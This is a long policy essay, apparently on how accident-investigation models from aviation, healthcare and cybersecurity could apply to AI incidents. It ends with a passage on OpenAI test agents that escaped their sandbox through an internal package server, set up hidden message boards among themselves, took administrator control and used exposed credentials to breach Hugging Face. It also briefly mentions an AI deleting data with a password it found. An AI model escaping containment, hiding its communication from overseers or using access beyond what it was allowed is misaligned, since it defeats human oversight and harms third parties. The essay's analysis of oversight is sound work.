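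The board continued to keep the parties out of the analysis, and it adopted the proposal on outside experts only in part. *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board* (Elias, 2006), a briefing for Congress, found that the NTSB had signed agreements with NASA, worked closely with several military laboratories and consulted academics. But all of them played supporting roles, without the standing of a manufacturer, an airline or a union. Six years after RAND reported, the people most deeply involved in investigations were still mostly those who could lose something from the findings.

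The NTSB's training improved slowly. The agency founded an academy in 2000 to improve its employees' technical skills, according to its *2000-2001 Annual Report To Congress*. In the 2005 fiscal year the academy used its classrooms less than 10 percent of the time they were available, and the agency expected to get 97 percent of its staff training elsewhere the following year. In 2006 GAO found that the NTSB had a detailed staffing plan but still no strategic training plan. By 2009 GAO reported that the NTSB had made significant progress on its recommendations, or fully implemented them, in every area of management where it had made any.

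Adding the extra staff took even longer. The agency had about 400 employees when RAND studied it and 396 in 2006, after tight budgets had forced it to shrink. It later grew, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)*, and its peak of 445 in fiscal year 2024 was roughly what RAND had asked for.

### Tesla and the Mountain View crash

On March 23, 2018, a Tesla Model X hit a concrete lane divider on a highway in Mountain View, California, and its driver, Walter Huang, died. The NTSB made Tesla a party to its investigation. A week after the crash, the company published a blog post saying that Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, had been on in the seconds before impact. In that post and a later statement, Tesla blamed driver error and defended the system's safety, according to Fox Business' *Tesla, NTSB clash over fatal car crash probe*.

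The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, on April 6. According to the NTSB's (2018) letter to Musk, Sumwalt raised an earlier release of crash data, explained the rules, and warned that the board typically revokes the status of parties that break them. Musk said that Tesla would like to stay. Around April 10, the company issued another statement to a local news outlet that had asked about Huang's family, saying that the driver was probably at fault. BuzzFeed News' *Tesla Has Been Kicked Off An Investigation Into A Fatal Crash* attributed the expulsion to this statement. In his letter, Sumwalt described the statement as incomplete, analytical and speculative about the cause. He told Musk on April 11 that Tesla was no longer a party.

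Tesla announced late that day that it had withdrawn, saying that it believed in transparency and could not accept an agreement that kept information from the public for over a year (Fortune, 2018). It also argued that the ban on releasing information about Autopilot harmed public safety (Business Insurance, *NTSB removes Tesla as a party in its probe of Autopilot crash*). The next day the NTSB announced that it had removed the company. Tesla repeated that it had withdrawn, and accused the board of caring more about headlines than safety and of releasing partial information itself. It also called the NTSB an advisory board and said that it would complain to Congress (Fortune, 2018).

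The NTSB's version is more convincing than Tesla's, which reached the public first. Korosec (2018), in *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation*, reported that Tesla "withdrew" to pre-empt the board's plan to eject it. Only five days before the withdrawal, Musk had asked for Tesla to remain a party, though he already knew about the silence rule. Tesla also remained a party to two other NTSB investigations, of a crash near Culver City and a battery fire in Lake Forest, which is hard to reconcile with an objection in principle to a long silence.

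Tesla still had to supply evidence after losing its party status. The NTSB said it expected the company, as the car's manufacturer, to keep cooperating with requests for data, and it could use subpoenas if Tesla refused. The board did obtain data from the car, and its preliminary report that June gave the vehicle's speed and steering in the seconds before impact. It is harder to say how much informal help the investigation lost. Tesla's engineers no longer sat in the groups, where they could have corrected a misreading or mentioned a record that nobody had thought to request.

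### Boeing's briefing on the door plug

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 near Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled a space left for an extra emergency exit. Boeing signed the party agreement two days later. By March 13 the NTSB had written to remind the company that it had to protect investigative information.

On June 25 Elizabeth Lund, Boeing's senior vice president for quality, briefed reporters on improvements in the company's factories. According to NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024), she disclosed unpublished information from the investigation and suggested what had caused the blowout. She also portrayed the investigation as a search for the individual responsible for the door plug work. The board objected strongly because it was looking for a probable cause rather than a person to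 blame. The board got the details of the briefing from a transcript that Boeing supplied on request.

In a letter to Boeing's chief executive two days later, the NTSB (2024) made the more serious complaint that some of what Lund told the press was "either inaccurate or unknown to the NTSB". If any of it was both true and new to investigators, Boeing had told journalists something it had not told the board, and so had broken its promise to share information with the board as well as its promise to stay silent in public. The letter also cited a June 18 statement by Boeing's chief engineer, Howard McKenzie, that a Dutch roll, a swaying motion, on a Southwest Airlines 737 MAX 8 had nothing to do with design or manufacturing. The NTSB was still investigating that event and had not ruled out either cause.

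The board considered removing Boeing as a party but instead cut off its access to the information that the NTSB produced as it built the factual record. Unlike the other parties, Boeing could not question other participants at the hearing planned for August 6 and 7, and the board would subpoena Boeing's witnesses. The NTSB also said that it would interview Lund and expected her to appear. Boeing kept all its duties as a party, including the duty to stay silent about the investigation, and the NTSB warned in its letter that Boeing could lose party status after another breach.

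The board also reported the matter to the Justice Department. Axios' *Boeing sanctioned by NTSB for "blatantly" violating investigative rules* (2024) reports that the department's fraud division was already examining whether Boeing had breached a 2021 settlement that spared it criminal charges over two fatal crashes. Boeing apologised, saying it deeply regretted the comments, which it had intended "to make clear our responsibility in the accident" (Swezey, *NTSB Sanctions Boeing for Disclosing Confidential Information*).

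### What the sanctions achieved

Warnings alone did not stop either company. Tesla spoke publicly again within days of Sumwalt's call to Musk, and Boeing did so about three months after its letter. Neither could claim not to know the rules, since Musk had heard them from the chairman and Boeing had been a party to many investigations over several decades. Evidently each company either judged the risk worth taking or failed to control what its executives said. These cases do not show how often the threat works, because a company that drafts a press release and decides not to issue it does not appear in the record.

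Expulsion is a weak penalty for talking publicly about an investigation because it releases a company from the party agreement that restricts what it can say. The board expelled Tesla for breaking this rule, and Korosec noted that leaving gave the company the freedom to share information that could influence public opinion. The Boeing sanction was better designed because it took away something the company wanted, kept it bound by the rule, and left the board able to expel it later.

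Both sanctions could have reduced safety, because a manufacturer that cannot see the evidence may fix its product later than it otherwise would, or fix the wrong thing. The NTSB can still warn a company about an urgent hazard, but the remaining risk may be one reason to use such sanctions sparingly.

Boeing's apology and Tesla's defiance may reflect the companies' different positions rather than any advantage of partial sanctions. Boeing depends on regulators' approval for every aircraft it sells and was trying to avoid a criminal case (Shepardson, 2024, *NTSB sanctions Boeing over release of 737 MAX investigation details*), so the referral to the Justice Department may have worried it more than losing a seat at the hearing. Tesla had less to fear because the NTSB could not recall its cars or order it to change Autopilot.

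The sanctions also provide little evidence about how well the party system enforces the duty to disclose. The board can easily learn that a party has spoken to reporters, but it may never discover that one has withheld a study. The NTSB said it was "dismayed" and "displeased" at not getting the 1980 study earlier, CBS News reported, but GAO's letter mentions no penalty. A penalty would have been hard to justify for an honest mistake, but without a reported penalty, the TWA case offers no evidence that the threat of losing party status deters companies from withholding information.

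### Whom the silence favours

The silence rule is formally neutral. The board punished Tesla for blaming a driver and Boeing for comments that Boeing said accepted responsibility. But the rule's effect depends on who else is speaking publicly. It does not bind victims' families or their lawyers, so a company may have to stay silent through months of accusations. Tesla made its last statement in reply to questions about Huang's family. The board itself may publish verified facts whenever it chooses.

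Still, the case for restraining Tesla was stronger. Tesla held the car's data and knew how Autopilot worked, while the man it blamed was dead. Without the rule, the party with the most evidence could release only the parts that suited it, and nobody outside the investigation could check them. The NTSB wrote in its letter to Boeing that each inaccurate statement forces the board to correct the record in public.

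The rule covers what parties say in public, not private pressure. After American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in New York in 2001, both the airline and Airbus, the plane's maker, lobbied board members intensely over the wording of the final report, according to Ellen Engleman Conners, who chaired the NTSB when the report came out. She said that lobbying had delayed investigations but had not changed a result. Yet the board voted, with two members dissenting, to reorder the causes its staff had proposed, putting more weight on the design of the rudder controls and less on American's pilot training. Elias notes that the new order matched the report's new recommendations, which is a respectable reason for the change. Outsiders could see the vote but not the conversations before it, so they had no good way to judge whether the lobbying had affected the result.

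The board has tried loosening the rule by agreement. After a dispute with American Airlines over statements to the press following a 1999 crash at Little Rock, it worked out a memorandum with the airlines' trade association. Airlines would coordinate with the NTSB daily and could comment on listed items, such as the type of aircraft. Carol Carmody, a nominee to the board who was then a consultant to the association, told the Senate Commerce Committee that those involved thought the memorandum had worked well after the Alaska Airlines crash of January 2000. She was speaking only weeks after that crash. The memorandum would not have helped Tesla or Boeing, because both wanted to talk about causes.

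## Investigation bodies that do not make companies parties

Outside the United States, air accident investigators usually reach a manufacturer's engineers through the manufacturer's government. England's health investigators do not let companies take part in investigations and rely instead on legal powers over witnesses and documents. Britain has legislated to do much the same for self-driving vehicles. In aviation, a company's engineers can still get closer to the final decision than they could in an American investigation, even though all these arrangements appear to keep companies more distant than the NTSB's does.

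### Advisers under Annex 13

Under ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the country where an aircraft crashes runs the investigation through an authority independent of its aviation regulator and of anyone else who could interfere. Other countries may each send an official, called an accredited representative, if the aircraft was registered, designed or assembled there or if its operator is based there. A representative may bring advisers, who can include the manufacturer's staff. The manufacturer proposes them, its government appoints them, and the representative supervises them.

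If a Boeing airliner crashes in Kenya, Kenya investigates and must notify the other countries entitled to take part, as the AAIB, Britain's air accident investigator, explains in its guidance. Under the American rule reproduced by FindLaw, the NTSB represents the United States. The NTSB can then bring Boeing engineers as its advisers, but Kenya controls the release of all information about the investigation, according to the NTSB.

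Airlines have a slightly stronger claim to a place in the investigation than manufacturers. The country representing the airline must appoint at least one adviser proposed by the airline, while the manufacturer's country may appoint an adviser but does not have to. If the manufacturer's country sends nobody, the Annex recommends that the investigators invite the manufacturer directly, on terms the investigators set.

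An adviser's position differs from a party's in several ways:

| | Adviser under Annex 13 | NTSB party |
|---|---|---|
| Who admits the company | Its own government, from staff the company proposes | The NTSB's investigator-in-charge |
| Who supervises its staff | The government's representative, within an investigation run by another country | NTSB investigators |
| Discussion of causes | Open to the representative, with advisers' help | Closed to parties |
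| Draft of the final report | Should reach the manufacturer through its government, for comment | NTSB staff write it without the parties |
| The company's written case | Often stays private | Goes into the public docket |
| Duty to disclose | Everything relevant, but the Annex sets no penalty | Everything relevant, on pain of losing party status |
| Public statements | Nothing on progress or findings without the investigating country's consent | Nothing from the investigation before the NTSB releases it, without approval |

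The third row matters most because representatives may take part in meetings that deliberate on the analysis, findings and causes, and their advisers may participate as far as the representatives need them to. Annex 13 therefore permits something close to what RAND warned the NTSB against, except that a government official stands between the company and the investigators. How well that official works as a buffer depends on which government they represent, since a government whose largest exporter built the aircraft may well share the exporter's view of the crash.

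The company also gets a late chance to comment. The investigating country sends its draft report to the other governments, which normally have 30 days to respond, or 60 if they ask for more time. The investigating country must then include the substance of their comments in the report or, if the commenting government prefers, attach the comments. The draft stays secret, so unless a government has its comments attached, outsiders cannot compare what a manufacturer asked for with what the investigators changed. Anyone can make that comparison for an NTSB investigation using the submissions in its docket.

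An AI version of this system would need matching agencies in different countries. If the garden-centre chain were Belgian and its developer American, Belgian investigators would want an American agency able to appoint and supervise the developer's engineers. Without one, they could use the Annex's fallback and invite the developer themselves, which would give the developer a role much like a party's.

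Governments can also have conflicts of interest, which is a weakness of routing everything through them. Some countries have ended investigations early or transferred them to other organisations, which delayed or prevented the final report. ATCNews' *ICAO strengthens global framework for accident investigations, addresses conflicts of interest* (2026) reports that ICAO's council responded in March with new guidance, after accidents that may have involved deliberate interference with aircraft. A country with a real or apparent conflict of interest may hand the investigation to another country or a regional body, or invite outsiders to observe it. These steps are optional, and the changes do not apply until November 2028.

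### Independence and records in European law

The European Union has made these principles binding law. *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) follows Annex 13 in deciding which country investigates, and requires every member state to have a permanent safety investigation authority. The authority must be independent of regulators, airports, air traffic control and anyone else whose interests could conflict with its work. It may not take outside instructions on how to run an investigation.

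The regulation also restricts regulators' involvement more than American law does. Investigators invite the EU's aviation safety agency to advise them only if it has no conflict of interest, while the FAA is automatically a party to every NTSB aviation investigation. In a case like the Potomac collision, where the FAA had laid out the helicopter route, European investigators would have had to consider whether to invite the regulator.

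Article 14 protects the investigation's records, including witness statements, the identities of people who gave evidence, medical details, cockpit recordings, and the investigators' notes, opinions and drafts. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) cites the EU rules for the claim that information from a major air accident investigation may be used only for safety purposes, and not for punishment or legal claims. That is the general rule, but a court or other competent authority can release a record if it decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to the current investigation and future ones.

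Annex 13 has nearly the same test. ICAO's reason for it is that people may stop talking openly to investigators if records are used for other purposes. The Annex's list of protected records mostly protects individuals and the investigators' own thinking. It does not include a manufacturer's design files, although a country may add to it. The Annex also tells countries to send anyone who wants a record to its original source where possible, and recommends that investigators keep only copies. A record therefore does not become secret everywhere just because an investigator has a copy.

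### England's health investigators

Winfield and colleagues put the number of safety incidents reported in England's National Health Service (NHS) at over two million a year, with around 50,000 causing moderate or severe harm or death. Hospitals examine most of these themselves, if anyone does. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates a small number that may hold wider lessons, in both NHS and private care. It opened in October 2023 under the Health and Care Act 2022, which forbids it to assess blame or liability.

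No hospital or device maker joins an HSSIB investigation as a party. HSSIB investigators can enter premises, inspect and seize documents and equipment, and require people to answer questions or produce records. Anyone who obstructs them, refuses without a reasonable excuse or knowingly misleads them commits an offence and can be fined. Witnesses may refuse to give answers that might incriminate them, and legally privileged documents are exempt. HSSIB's predecessor, which began work inside the NHS in 2017, had none of these powers and had to rely on voluntary cooperation.

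The Act lets HSSIB compel people to give evidence but restricts what it can do with that evidence. If a nurse tells an investigator that she gave a patient the wrong dose while covering two wards, her statement is protected material, and HSSIB cannot pass it to her employer, her professional regulator or a lawyer for the patient's family. An HSSIB employee who knowingly discloses it without authority commits a crime. The final report can still explain that short staffing led to a dosing error, but courts and disciplinary tribunals generally cannot use the report as evidence.

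The main exceptions are narrow. HSSIB can disclose protected material when its own investigation requires it, or to prosecute someone for obstructing an investigation. The chief investigator can warn a person who can address a serious and continuing risk to patients or the public, but may disclose only what is necessary for that purpose. Anyone else who wants the material disclosed must apply to the High Court, which decides whether the interests of justice outweigh the damage to safety and the risk of deterring future witnesses.

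The protection applies to what HSSIB holds, so the family can still ask the hospital for the patient's drug chart. But they may never hear the nurse's account, which is a real loss if that account is the only explanation of what happened that night. The NTSB's factual reports would give them more information.

HSSIB may not stay a separate body. In July 2025 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash, a doctor and NHS chair, found that too many organisations were making poorly coordinated recommendations on patient safety. It proposed moving HSSIB's work into the Care Quality Commission, the regulator that inspects hospitals and can prosecute them, and the government accepted this. The move needs legislation because HSSIB was created by statute. A merged body could keep the legal protection for witnesses, but a nurse would be confiding in part of the organisation that inspects her hospital.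 Congress took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation to avoid that kind of overlap.

### Inspectors for self-driving vehicles

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closer to AI, since the driver is software. It allows the British transport secretary to appoint inspectors to investigate incidents involving authorised self-driving vehicles. Under the Act, their job is to find out how to reduce the risk of harm, not to establish blame or liability. They can enter premises, examine and remove evidence, and require people to provide information.

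A company that makes the driving software therefore has to answer the inspectors' questions but is not a party to the investigation. Elsewhere the Act makes it a crime for the company responsible for a self-driving vehicle to withhold safety information that the government is entitled to, or to give the government false information. Prosecution is a more serious threat than losing party status, particularly to a company like Tesla that says it would rather give up that status.

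Nobody can yet judge how well this works. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027, and that small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses could start in spring 2026. On that timetable, driverless vehicles could carry paying passengers for a year or more before the full system was in place.

### Chatzipanagiotis on the EU's AI rules

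Under the EU's AI Act, the company that supplied the system conducts the first investigation of a serious incident and must cooperate with the authorities, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. Michael Chatzipanagiotis, a legal scholar, compares this approach with aviation's in *Incident Reporting and Investigation under the AI Act* (2026). According to *Beyond Training*, he argues that the EU should separate the reporting of AI incidents from liability and create independent authorities to investigate them.

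The two halves of the proposal support each other. A company that reports an incident to a body that can fine it has a reason to describe the incident narrowly. A promise not to use the report against the company helps only if the company believes it, and the promise is easier to believe from a body that cannot impose fines. An independent investigator also spares the company the awkwardness of deciding how closely to examine its own managers. Winfield and colleagues make a similar point with an imaginary care robot that fails to call for help when an elderly woman collapses. Her family would depend entirely on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn why, and the manufacturer might lack the tools to find out.

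People harmed by an AI system need evidence too, and companies could use separation to hide it. An AI law could address this as aviation does, by protecting some records and leaving the underlying facts available. Aviation's openness would be harder to copy because it depends on trust as well as legal protection. Pilots and airlines have decades of experience with investigators who kept their word, and a new AI authority would have no such record. Separation would probably increase reporting, but candour is unlikely to reach aviation's levels in the first few years.

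### Distance, knowledge and speed

HSSIB and the vehicle inspectors keep companies further from their investigations than the NTSB or Annex 13 does. No company employee helps write up the facts or gathers material for a lawsuit. But powers to compel evidence work best when investigators know what to ask for and where to look. A seizure power would probably not have led the NTSB to Boeing's missing fuel-tank study, though including Boeing's engineers in the investigation did not uncover it either.

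How much technical knowledge an investigation loses by excluding companies depends heavily on the field. HSSIB can do without the hospital's own surgeons as partners because thousands of other surgeons understand the operation and have no stake in the case. Knowledge of a particular aircraft is concentrated in the company that designed it, which is presumably why Annex 13 lets manufacturers take part despite its emphasis on independence. AI models are more like aircraft, because most of the people who know a model well work for its developer.

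It is less clear that excluding companies makes investigations much longer. Under Annex 13, investigators should publish a final report within 12 months if possible, and the NTSB took almost exactly that long to investigate the Potomac collision, with eleven parties helping. Excluding companies probably delays early warnings more than final reports. Investigators can recommend urgent safety measures at any stage, as Annex 13 requires, but may need longer to recognise a fault without the company's engineers.

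That delay could matter more for AI than for aircraft, because a developer can change or replace a model long before a year-long investigation ends. Winfield and colleagues note that airlines and hospitals investigate minor events themselves in days or weeks, but generally look only at risks within their own organisation. In the garden-centre case, neither the chain nor the developer could explain the deletion by looking only within its own organisation, since the password was in the chain's files and the tendency to use it was in the developer's model. An independent body could compel evidence from both and bring in the developer's engineers as supervised advisers. It would do better to exclude those engineers from its discussions of causes, following the NTSB rather than Annex 13.

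## The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board was the main American attempt to apply the accident-board idea to software. It examined major hacking incidents from 2022 until January 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members. The board could not compel anyone to give evidence, and it did not include the company under review as a party to the fact-finding. But employees of other companies sat on the board and helped decide what had gone wrong.

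### A board created without Congress

President Biden ordered the board's creation in *Executive Order 14028* (May 2021). A few months earlier, the government had been dealing with SolarWinds, an attack in which Russian state hackers used malicious code and a flaw in a Microsoft product to steal information from federal agencies, including the Treasury.

The board was created by executive order, which is quicker than a statute but cannot allocate money or grant subpoena power. The board therefore had no subpoena power or dedicated funding, and it also had no full-time staff, ProPublica reported. Its 15 members were unpaid volunteers, eight from federal agencies and seven from the private sector. The Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) housed the board. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) Members* lists Robert Silvers, an under secretary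 at the department, as chair and Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, as his deputy.

The cyber board reversed the NTSB's arrangement, in which companies supply facts but do not decide the findings. The company under review was only a witness, while employees of other companies deliberated on the causes and shared responsibility for the findings. In the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), the record of a January hearing, the security executive Tarah Wheeler says that under this model the head of the FAA, Boeing's chief pilot and Delta's chief revenue officer would conduct NTSB investigations.

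### Log4j, Lapsus$ and the case the board skipped

The executive order required the board to begin with SolarWinds, but the board never reviewed that attack. Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas and CISA Director Jen Easterly instead assigned it a newly discovered flaw in Log4j, software that millions of computers use. In July 2022 the board reported that it knew of no significant attacks on critical infrastructure through the flaw, and made 19 recommendations. Its second review covered Lapsus$, a hacking group that had broken into large organisations by simple means. The board recommended login methods that resist phishing and better security at phone companies.

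Neither review focused on the conduct of one powerful company, so neither showed whether the board could get damaging information from one. Wheeler thought the advice was too obvious. She told the senators that it amounted to patching software and using better multifactor authentication, and that the board had not traced where each organisation's processes had failed. Silvers replied to such criticism by pointing to results, including new federal rules related to mobile phones.

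Jeff Greene led the White House team that drafted the order and later joined the board. In *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025), he considers Log4j a close call that probably deserved a review. He thinks Lapsus$ did not deserve one, because the industry already knew the group well and the board had no special insight to add. He blames the order, which told the board to review a "significant cyber incident" but gave little guidance on choosing one.

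Silvers defended the decision to skip SolarWinds, saying that government and industry had already studied it closely. Homeland Security also said that the order's 90-day deadline could not be met. GAO at first found that the board had not carried out the president's instruction, then changed its conclusion after the department objected. It accepted as substitutes the Log4j report, which mentions SolarWinds once outside its footnotes, and an unpublished White House review that GAO had not seen.

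Senator Ron Wyden suspected another motive. He said a SolarWinds review would have had to document serious negligence by the government, and federal officials held most of the board's seats. Nobody has shown that this was the motive, but the suspicion is hard to dispel when a department chooses the cases for a board that may have to criticise the government. This is one reason to let an investigator choose its own cases.

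The board's failure to review the SolarWinds attack may have done harm. ProPublica later reported a whistleblower's account that Microsoft had long known about the flaw used in the attack and had refused to address it. He was not identified or interviewed for any of the SolarWinds reports. Some experts and officials thought an early review could have exposed Microsoft's weak security culture in time to prevent a Chinese hack in 2023. The department answered that the two incidents were quite different. A review of one flaw probably would not have uncovered the other, but a review of how Microsoft's managers weighed security against profit might have helped with both.

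### The Exchange Online intrusion

In May 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to China began reading email on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud service. They got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They had obtained a cryptographic key that Microsoft used to sign the digital tokens that let users into their accounts, so they could forge tokens of their own. The key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open corporate and government mailboxes too.

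State Department analysts discovered the intrusion in June 2023 and told Microsoft. They found it with a custom alert that used a log Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Mayorkas gave the board the case that August. It finished its report less than eight months later, on March 20, 2024, and the Department of Homeland Security published it on April 2, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*.

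Six members recused themselves. Three were from the private sector, including Adkins, whose employer competes with Microsoft. The other three were officials, two from the Office of the National Cyber Director and one from the FBI, and each agency sent one replacement. Members had to recuse themselves if a review examined their employer's products or a competitor's, or if they had a financial interest in it, but the department would not say why the three officials had recused themselves.

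After the recusals, eight officials and four people from outside government remained. Dmitri Alperovitch, who served as deputy chair for this review, had co-founded CrowdStrike, a security company that the board interviewed. CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency each gave evidence and had a representative among the reviewers. The recusals dealt with the most obvious commercial conflicts, but agencies that had helped respond to the intrusion still took part in judging the response.

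### What Microsoft supplied and what the board found

From November 2023, Microsoft gave the board extensive briefings and written answers. It said it had drawn up 46 hypotheses about how the hackers might have obtained the key and was still investigating them. The board's leaders thanked Microsoft for its full cooperation and said they believed it had answered every question as well as it could.

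The board also questioned Microsoft's rivals, including Google, Amazon and Oracle, about how they protect their own systems. Google, for example, relied as far as possible on tokens it recorded when issuing them, so that it could recognise forgeries. These interviews helped the board test whether Microsoft had followed normal industry practice. The rivals' role was much like that of a party to an NTSB investigation.

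The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". Microsoft had replaced its consumer signing keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic process for replacing those keys and no alert for old ones that were still active. A key from 2016 therefore still worked in 2023. Microsoft had also let an engineer from a newly acquired company connect to its network with a laptop that the same hackers had already compromised. The board traced these errors to decisions by Microsoft's leadership, which had given too little priority to security investment and risk management.

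The board never learned how or when the hackers stole the key. Microsoft did not have the logs that might have shown it. On September 6, 2023, the company published a blog post saying that the hackers had probably taken the key from a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails, which they had reached through the engineer's account. Microsoft soon realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key. It admitted this to the board in November but did not correct the post until March 12, 2024, after repeated questions. In the meantime it told the board that the errors were "not material". It also said that describing how it was considering an update would reveal privileged communications with its lawyers.

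The NTSB's party agreement would have barred such a post, but the Cyber Safety Review Board had no such agreement with Microsoft. It could only keep asking, and then describe the delay in its report. For those six months, customers could believe that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw, although nobody knew how the key had got out.

### How much the Microsoft review proves

The review is good evidence that a company will sometimes volunteer information for a report that condemns it. But Microsoft had little to gain from silence, because the State Department had discovered the intrusion and held some of the logs, and the government was an important customer as well as a victim. Outsiders also cannot easily check how complete Microsoft's answers were. Many of the report's footnotes cite only "Microsoft, Board Meeting" or "Anonymized", whereas the NTSB has a public docket.

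While the review was still under way, Wheeler had told the senators that real answers often lie about three layers deeper than what she understood the board to be receiving. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned afterwards that other companies might not cooperate as fully as his had. Greene, who advised the chair during the review, shares that worry. He wants the board to have a limited and strictly controlled power to compel cooperation, which he expects it would seldom need to use.

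Microsoft had fixed the immediate problem long before the report came out. Between June 24 and July 3, 2023, it revoked the stolen key, repaired the flaw that let consumer keys open other accounts, and began issuing new keys from safer systems. After the report, it promised to carry out all of the board's recommendations. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told all staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority.

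Greene credits the board with this change of direction, but he helped create the board, and Microsoft had announced a broad security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. Rob Joyce, a board member, wrote days after the report's publication that he had seen the company make a significant effort to improve (Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*). The report probably strengthened a reform that had already begun. Nadella's instruction and Joyce's impression do not show how much safer Microsoft's systems became.

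### Competitors as judges

Smith told a House committee that it was a mistake to put a company's competitors on the board reviewing it. Silvers said that every member went through a rigorous check for conflicts. Recusing competitors would address Smith's objection, but it could also exclude the people who know most about securing a large cloud service, because they tend to work for companies that sell one. Trey Herr, a cybersecurity scholar at the Atlantic Council, told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that a board with no potential conflicts would be too disconnected from the systems it investigates to be useful. He proposed a core of full-time members, plus substitutes with similar expertise for anyone who had to step aside. Greene would let the board add temporary voting members for each case.

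Wheeler objected to part-time service itself, arguing that members with other full-time jobs lack the time, freedom and authority for a thorough and independent investigation. She wanted Congress to fund an independent agency with full-time investigators. Silvers answered that a new agency would be very expensive, take many years to build, and draw scarce specialists away from the rest of the government. The scarcity of specialists is a serious concern, though the party system offers a way around it.

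Having company employees on the board also made it harder to give it stronger powers. In 2023 Homeland Security proposed a law that would have made the board permanent, with its own funding, full-time staff and limited subpoena power, but no one in Congress sponsored the bill. Wheeler supported subpoena power for an independent board but firmly opposed it for the existing one, since industry members could use it against competitors. John Miller, a lawyer for a trade association of large technology companies, had the same concern and doubted that excluding those members from subpoena decisions would resolve it. The NTSB largely avoids this problem because parties have no say over its subpoenas.

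Miller's members also wanted the law to keep everything they gave the board out of lawsuits, regulatory proceedings and public-records requests. That is more protection than an NTSB party gets. It would make companies more willing to talk, but could leave victims with less evidence than victims of a plane crash have.

### Dismissal during the Salt Typhoon review

The board's fourth review concerned Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into American telecommunications companies. This time the board began while the companies were still trying to remove the intruders. Some companies feared that CISA, which was helping them, would pass what it learned to the board. Greene, then a senior CISA official, spent a lot of time assuring them it would not. He found they were more comfortable sharing embarrassing details with criminal investigators and intelligence agencies than with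 CISA. He now calls the board's closeness to CISA perhaps the biggest mistake in its design, and thinks the board should start a review only after an incident is over.

On January 20, 2025, the first day of the new Trump administration, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees, including those on the Cyber Safety Review Board. His memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*. The department told outgoing members that they could reapply, Gizmodo reported. One commentator in SecurityInfoWatch's *Trump administration disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* called such dismissals ordinary when administrations change, and another thought the board had gained little traction.

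Unlike most advisory committees, the board was conducting an investigation when its members were dismissed. One of them said that the review, of Salt Typhoon, was at an early stage, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). Katie Moussouris, a former member, expected any successors to have to start again, because interview notes would not give them the full context of what witnesses had said. An agency with permanent investigators would have kept much of that knowledge. The NTSB would also be harder to shut down, because Congress would have to change the law to abolish it, whereas an acting secretary dismissed all the cyber board's members with a memo.

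In May 2025, four Democratic senators asked the Department of Homeland Security to re-establish the board (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025). By September, the administration had appointed no new members, though it had kept the order that created the board while repealing other cybersecurity orders. In November 2026, lawmakers from both parties proposed a new review board that would cover AI as well as cybersecurity (DiMolfetta, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, 2026).

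## The investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. OpenAI and Hugging Face each examined their own systems, and OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour within agreed limits. No public board led the investigation behind the main reports.

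### From the first warnings to the reports

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can use a particular flaw to break into a piece of software. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. It had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products have, to measure the models' full hacking ability. But the agents could reach Artifactory, an internal server that supplied software packages, and they got out through it.

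The trouble had started two months earlier. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), an agent in a training run left a note on Artifactory on May 12, asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into an unauthorised message board. Around May 26 an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed forbidden internet access. On June 27 a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after agents knocked the server out through heavy use, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server down, closed some of the gaps, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

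Agents had a new message board running by the next day. On July 10, one of them posted Hugging Face credentials it had found exposed on the internet. From July 11 to July 13, agents spread through parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied private data and code. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13 and announced the intrusion on July 16.

OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. It began investigating after an alert on July 19, and the next day it contacted Hugging Face about credentials it had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and had found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. On August 26 it published a 37-page report, and the outside researchers published a 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical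 report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

### Who investigated what

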